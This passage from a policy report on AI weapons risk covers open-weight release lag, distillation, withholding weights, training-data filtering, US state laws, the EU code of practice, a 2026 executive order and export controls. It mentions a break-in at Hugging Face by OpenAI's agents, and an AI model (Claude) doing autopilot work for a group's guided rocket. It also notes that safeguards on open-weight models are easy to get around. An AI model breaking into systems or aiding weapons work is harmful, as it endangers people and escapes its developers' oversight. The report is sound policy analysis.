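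An open-weight developer can also give defenders more time by delaying release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August because of the model's cyber ability. Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and also alerted organisations to flaws in their systems. In the example, a two-week delay from month 4 would reduce the share of vulnerable machines from 34% to about 29%. This is useful, but a company that has to replace its old systems needs much longer than two weeks.

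Other weapons call for other defences, and many of these take longer than the lag.

| Defence | Possible in 4 to 7 months | Unlikely in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Installing fixes that already exist | Replacing equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes |
| Screening DNA orders | Stricter checks by suppliers that already screen | A legal duty on every supplier |
| Controls on materials | Warning suppliers about suspicious orders | New international controls, or recovering goods already sold |
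| Defences against drones | Moving existing equipment to the most likely targets | Protecting every school, power station and crowd |

The right-hand column is partly a guess, but the overdue US update on DNA screening supports it, since the delay was longer than the time open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones.

Attackers also need time to prepare, which helps defenders most against physical weapons. If a group needs ten months to build and test a drone after it gets the software, defenders have 14 to 17 months in all. But someone who downloads a model for cyberattacks can start the same day.

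Defenders should also check that a defence will still work against the better model. In Anthropic's simulation, losing GPS defeated K3's navigation software but not always Opus 5's. A government that spent the lead time only on GPS jammers would have a defence that the better model's software could sometimes overcome.

### Copying a model through its answers

The lag may be short partly because laboratories copy closed models through distillation. A laboratory sends a strong model many questions and tasks and saves the answers, along with the steps the model took if those are visible. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The laboratory doesn't need the strong model's weights, and it avoids much of the work of finding out how to solve the problems.

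Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of copying Claude in this way. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

These claims are hard for outsiders to check. Two models may give similar answers because one was trained on the other's answers or because both were trained on similar text, including the many AI answers people have posted online. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than eight weeks later, on 16 June, so Z.ai could have used GPT-5.5's answers in the last stages of training, but probably not to build the whole model.

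Copying shortens the lag because the follower can start as soon as the leader's model is available. The lag then also depends on whom the leader serves, because a rival has fewer chances to collect answers from a developer's strongest model if only vetted organisations can use it. A classifier that blocks answers about pathogens also keeps those answers out of the copy, but the copy can still be trained on good answers to ordinary programming questions, which are what someone writing guidance software mostly needs. Copying may therefore shorten the lag more for drones and cyberattacks than for biology.

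A model trained on another model's answers may seem closer to the original in ability than it is. It tends to do best on tasks like those it was trained on, which often resemble public tests, and worse on unusual ones. It could therefore be further behind the original on a real weapons project than on those tests. But the copy doesn't inherit the original's classifiers or account checks, so even a less capable copy can be more useful to someone the original's developer would block.

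### Withholding the most dangerous models

One response is to publish the weights of most models but withhold those above a danger threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with how open each release is depending on a rigorous risk assessment. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

Some Chinese developers have moved toward withholding their models' weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek announced in December 2026 that it may withhold a model's weights if the model is at or beyond the frontier in a risk area such as cybercrime or biological weapons. To publish the weights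 of such a model, DeepSeek would need an analysis that documents a margin of safety.

DeepSeek would document that margin internally, so outsiders may not be able to judge it. Actualno also cites a count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only about 31 (3.6%) had published safety test results.

The main weakness of withholding is that nearly everyone has to take part. If five laboratories can build a dangerous model and four withhold theirs, the fifth decides when the public gets one. Withholding still helps if it delays the release, because defenders get more time. It is unclear whether China will require withholding. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

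### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. This could protect an open-weight model better than refusals do, because users can't uncover knowledge that the model never learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt or the model found it with a search tool. Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters, and a model of that size may be better at working out what the filter removed.

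Filtering reportedly works less well for cyberattacks. A biology filter can look for texts about particular pathogens and methods, but much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which developers want to keep. The same problem applies to guidance software.

Developers are trying to reduce their models' cyber ability anyway. Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. A skilled user may be able to restore some of that ability with more training. A developer that trains on another model's answers also has to filter them, or they may bring back the missing knowledge.

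### Accepting the spread and investing in defence

People who favour open-weight models think the benefits are worth the risk. AISI, which warns about the risk, lists many of the same benefits. A hospital or company can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a special task and keep using it even if the developer wants to withdraw it. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety work requires. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* lists lower cost and less central control over access to information as further benefits, and describes government restrictions as a greater risk at present than the models.

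Cato also points out that some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell closed models. This is a good reason to discount what Anthropic and OpenAI say about open-weight rivals, but AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, also found that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to get around.

Open models can help defenders directly, as when Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to adapt.

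Papadatos has the better argument about organisations that are slow to update, which are the most likely to be vulnerable when a downloadable model arrives. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. That doesn't show how much the model helped them, or whether they had downloaded it.

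Investment in defence is needed whichever policy governments choose, because no one can recall the models already published. The case for relying on defence alone is strongest for cyberattacks, where the same model can help find the flaws and a fix can reach many machines quickly. It is weakest for biology, where a single failure could kill a great many people and filtering seems to work best. Guidance software is harder to place because neither filtering nor developers' current thresholds offer much protection. For now, most of the protection has to come from stopping the drone or the people building it.

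## Writing laws and rules that keep up with new models

A law can require safeguards from developers that would not adopt them voluntarily, but legislators can't change it every time a new model appears. New York's legislature passed its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, amended it in March 2026 and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, it grows about fourteenfold in the roughly 18 months between the law's passage and its effective date, so a list of the dangerous abilities of 2025 would have been out of date before the law took effect.

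### What counts as dangerous weapons help

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a kind of harm and names no particular abilities. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both parts of this definition, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the weapons help as if either were enough.

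New York's law at first required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That is much narrower than requiring it to be foreseeable, because a 1% chance of a catastrophe may be foreseeable but isn't probable. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law uses California's definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses it too. A company can therefore assess the same risks for all three states, but any gap in the definition affects all three laws.

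None of the three laws defines "expert-level". A regulator who judged only the quality of the answers could find expert-level help even where the model made little difference, as in the chemical part of Amazon's study. The regulator could also overlook help that did make a difference, since a novice might get further with patient, ordinary advice than with an expert's.

The laws set the baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer can't excuse its model's help by showing that an open-weight model gives the same answer, so the baseline doesn't automatically rise with every release. It could still rise indirectly if people post models' answers on ordinary websites, because the laws don't specify whether such a page is a source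 other than a foundation model.

The exception also covers only information. A model that diagnoses a user's failed experiment gives help that isn't on any website, even if every fact it uses can be found online. The same is true of a model that spends three days writing and testing code.

Conventional weapons are almost entirely outside the definition. Help with a bomb that killed 100 people would not count, because a bomb is not a CBRN weapon. An autonomous drone might count if a frontier model on board carried out a killing without human oversight, but the small language model that the Russian team planned to put on each drone would probably fall below the laws' size limit. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they don't restrict lawful military use.

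The definition includes radiological and nuclear weapons, so a developer that relied only on Anthropic's or OpenAI's current weapons thresholds would not cover all of it.

The EU takes a more open-ended approach. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". One example the European Commission gives is lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, or by using another method.

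The code lists risks that every signatory must assess, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and requires each signatory to look for others. Conventional weapons are not on the list, but a developer could identify help with them as a systemic risk. The code doesn't set a baseline year. Each developer defines its own danger levels, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached.

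### Who sets the danger level

The state laws also let developers decide what level of risk counts as dangerous. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches one. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company with less revenue that trains a model using that much computation must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to publish any assessment of weapons risks.

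*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028, and the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage barred the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and gave the auditor access to unredacted documents.

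The audit tests whether a company follows its own rules. Akerman, another law firm, compares this to securities law, which requires disclosure and leaves the judgment to the public. If a developer loosened a weapons threshold, as Anthropic arguably did in May 2026, it would have to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then check whether the company followed the new version.

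### What triggers a new assessment

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release | Full assessment before release |
| More training | Same, if the developer considers the model substantially modified | New full assessment if the change undermines the earlier case for safety |
| New tools, or more computation per answer | No separate trigger | Same as for more training |
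| Serious incident | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Report within 2 to 15 days, and a new assessment if the incident undermines the case for safety |
| Date | Yearly review of the framework | New assessment every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |

The EU triggers fit the ways models become more dangerous much better than the state laws' triggers do. A model given a flight simulator and permission to run code may become far more useful for developing guidance software without any new training. If that change materially undermined the earlier case for safety, the EU code would require the developer to finish a new full assessment before offering it. Under the state laws, the developer decides whether such a change is substantial, but must explain in its framework how it decides.

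The code also counts near misses and incidents involving another company's similar model. If one developer discovered that a weapons group had used its model successfully, a rival with a similar model might have to reassess its own. The code also requires developers to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest danger level they have reached so far. The state laws impose no comparable duty.

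Enforcement of the EU rules is recent. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information or recall a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Lighter checks and small upgrades

Full assessments are expensive, so the EU code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already shown to be safe. Its developer doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release, publish a summary of its report or update the report every six months. The developer must still justify the comparison to the EU's AI Office. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the comparison is based partly on benchmark scores and can also excuse a developer from outside evaluation.

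This is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model, but the choice of reference model matters. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model that can write software to land a delivery drone on a moving platform, and the software succeeds in 20% of attempts. The developer then releases an update every month, and each one adds four percentage points. It treats a rise of more than five points as a reason for a new assessment. (All the figures are invented.)

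| Month | Success rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 28% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 4 | 36% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 6 | 44% | 4 points | 24 points |
| 8 | 52% | 4 points | 32 points |

As in the earlier boat example, every update passes if the developer compares it only with the previous one, even though the success rate has more than doubled by month 6. If the developer compares each update with the version it fully assessed, the second update triggers a new assessment. A six-month deadline would catch the change in month 6, unless the developer could claim the exemption for similar models by comparing the update with the previous version.

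Comparing with the fully assessed version also requires less testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 24%, the developer would need about 1,700 independent attempts with each version, but only about 30 with each to detect a rise from 20% to 52%. A developer that runs a few hundred attempts for each update could honestly report no significant change eight times in a row.

The state laws account well for gradual increases in training when determining which models they cover. They add the computation for later training to that of the original run, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 operations by splitting the work into stages. But once a model passes that threshold, further increases in the total don't trigger anything else, and new tools don't add to the total.

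Another exemption in the EU code uses a moving baseline. A developer need not follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. But which model is less capable depends on the task. In Anthropic's drone tests, the downloadable Kimi K3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 at some tasks and lost to it at others. A developer should therefore compare the models on each dangerous task before using this exemption.

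### The executive order of 2 June 2026

US federal policy relies on cooperation with developers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models".

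Developers can then volunteer for a review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises them to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release. Developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners who get the model early, although A&O Shearman notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing under this part of the order. Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless describes the framework as voluntary with mandatory implications. A company that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse early access, especially after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

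The Washington Examiner reports that several companies, including Google and Microsoft, had already agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. CAISI's predecessor had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were also voluntary and gave the agency no power to block a release.

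GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent case after the August deadline. OpenAI judged the model Critical by the company's own threshold, and outsiders can't compare this judgment with the NSA's standard, which is secret.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber ability. CAISI's biology tests and the National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic cover some of what it leaves out. Conventional weapons have received less attention, apart from the bombing scenario in the Government Accountability Office's covert test. A 30-day review would be long enough to run simulated cyberattacks, but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which needed eight weeks for the sessions alone.

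### Export controls and a model's answers

Export controls cover conventional weapons. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, apply to a list of military goods that includes missiles and many armed drones. They restrict the export of technical data, meaning information needed to design, build or operate such a weapon. They also restrict "defense services", which include helping a foreign person design, build, test or use one.

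Technical data doesn't include general engineering principles taught at universities or information already in the public domain, but the definition of a defence service has no matching exception. An American engineer who tuned the Yemen group's autopilot for its guided rocket would almost certainly have needed a licence, even if every equation came from a textbook. Claude did similar work for the group. The definition of a defence service therefore fits an AI agent's work better than the state laws' definition does, but it was written for people and companies that know whom they are helping.

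No court appears to have decided whether a model's answer can be a defence service. A developer could argue that it sells a general tool and that the user does the engineering, as with a spreadsheet. That argument is fairly convincing for a chatbot that explains aerodynamics, but weaker for an agent that does the whole task.

A developer's liability can also depend on what it knew. Under the State Department's rules, a company can face civil penalties for an unintentional violation, but criminal penalties require a wilful violation. Separate Commerce Department rules forbid Americans to knowingly support certain foreign missile and CBRN weapons programmes without a licence. Under those rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. If monitoring software flagged a missile project and the developer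 kept serving the account, the warning could become evidence against the developer. That might discourage developers from monitoring closely, although deliberately avoiding the facts would also be risky.

Giving controlled information to a foreign person inside the US can also count as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses isn't enough to comply. A developer would have to check its users' nationality or keep the model from giving controlled answers to anyone.

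It is also unclear how far the government can restrict information that a company publishes. In 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to remove its files for 3D-printed guns from the internet. Years of lawsuits did not clearly settle when such files are protected speech. The same question could arise over an open-weight model that can write guidance software, and it would be harder to answer because the weights are not instructions for any particular weapon.

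### Fixed numbers or an agency's judgment

The argument for writing a number into law is that everyone can tell whether the law applies to them. A company can usually calculate in advance whether training a model will take more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

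However, computation is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers may be good at one kind of weapons work and still fall below the limit. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. From 2027, the department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered. This review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it isn't designed to add conventional weapons.

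An agency can move faster because it doesn't need a new law. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that agencies must maintain the NSA benchmark as well as develop it, presumably so that it keeps up with new models. The firm contrasts the benchmark with the EU's public criteria. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that a classified standard may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice.

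Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a cyber test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. The government could keep the test questions secret but still publish which abilities and harms the threshold covers. Developers would then have some warning of what to prepare for, and the public could see when the standard changed.

New York gives an agency a smaller role. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office that can write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements. It can recommend changes to the law but has no express power to change the definition of catastrophic risk. This makes the law more predictable for companies, but the office probably couldn't respond to a sudden improvement in guidance software by adding missiles to the definition.

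Legislators would do better to write into law the parts that go out of date slowly and let an agency adjust the rest. A duty to reassess a model after a set time, or to compare it with the last version that had a full assessment, would make as much sense for a model from 2030 as for one from 2026. The score that counts as dangerous would go out of date sooner, so an agency could update it after publishing its reasons and allowing time for comment, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

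However, an agency that can act quickly may still fail to do so, as the overdue US update on DNA screening shows. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving each threshold an expiry date and setting a stricter default that applies if the agency doesn't renew the threshold. The default would sometimes be too strict, but it would give both developers and the agency a reason to finish the review on time.
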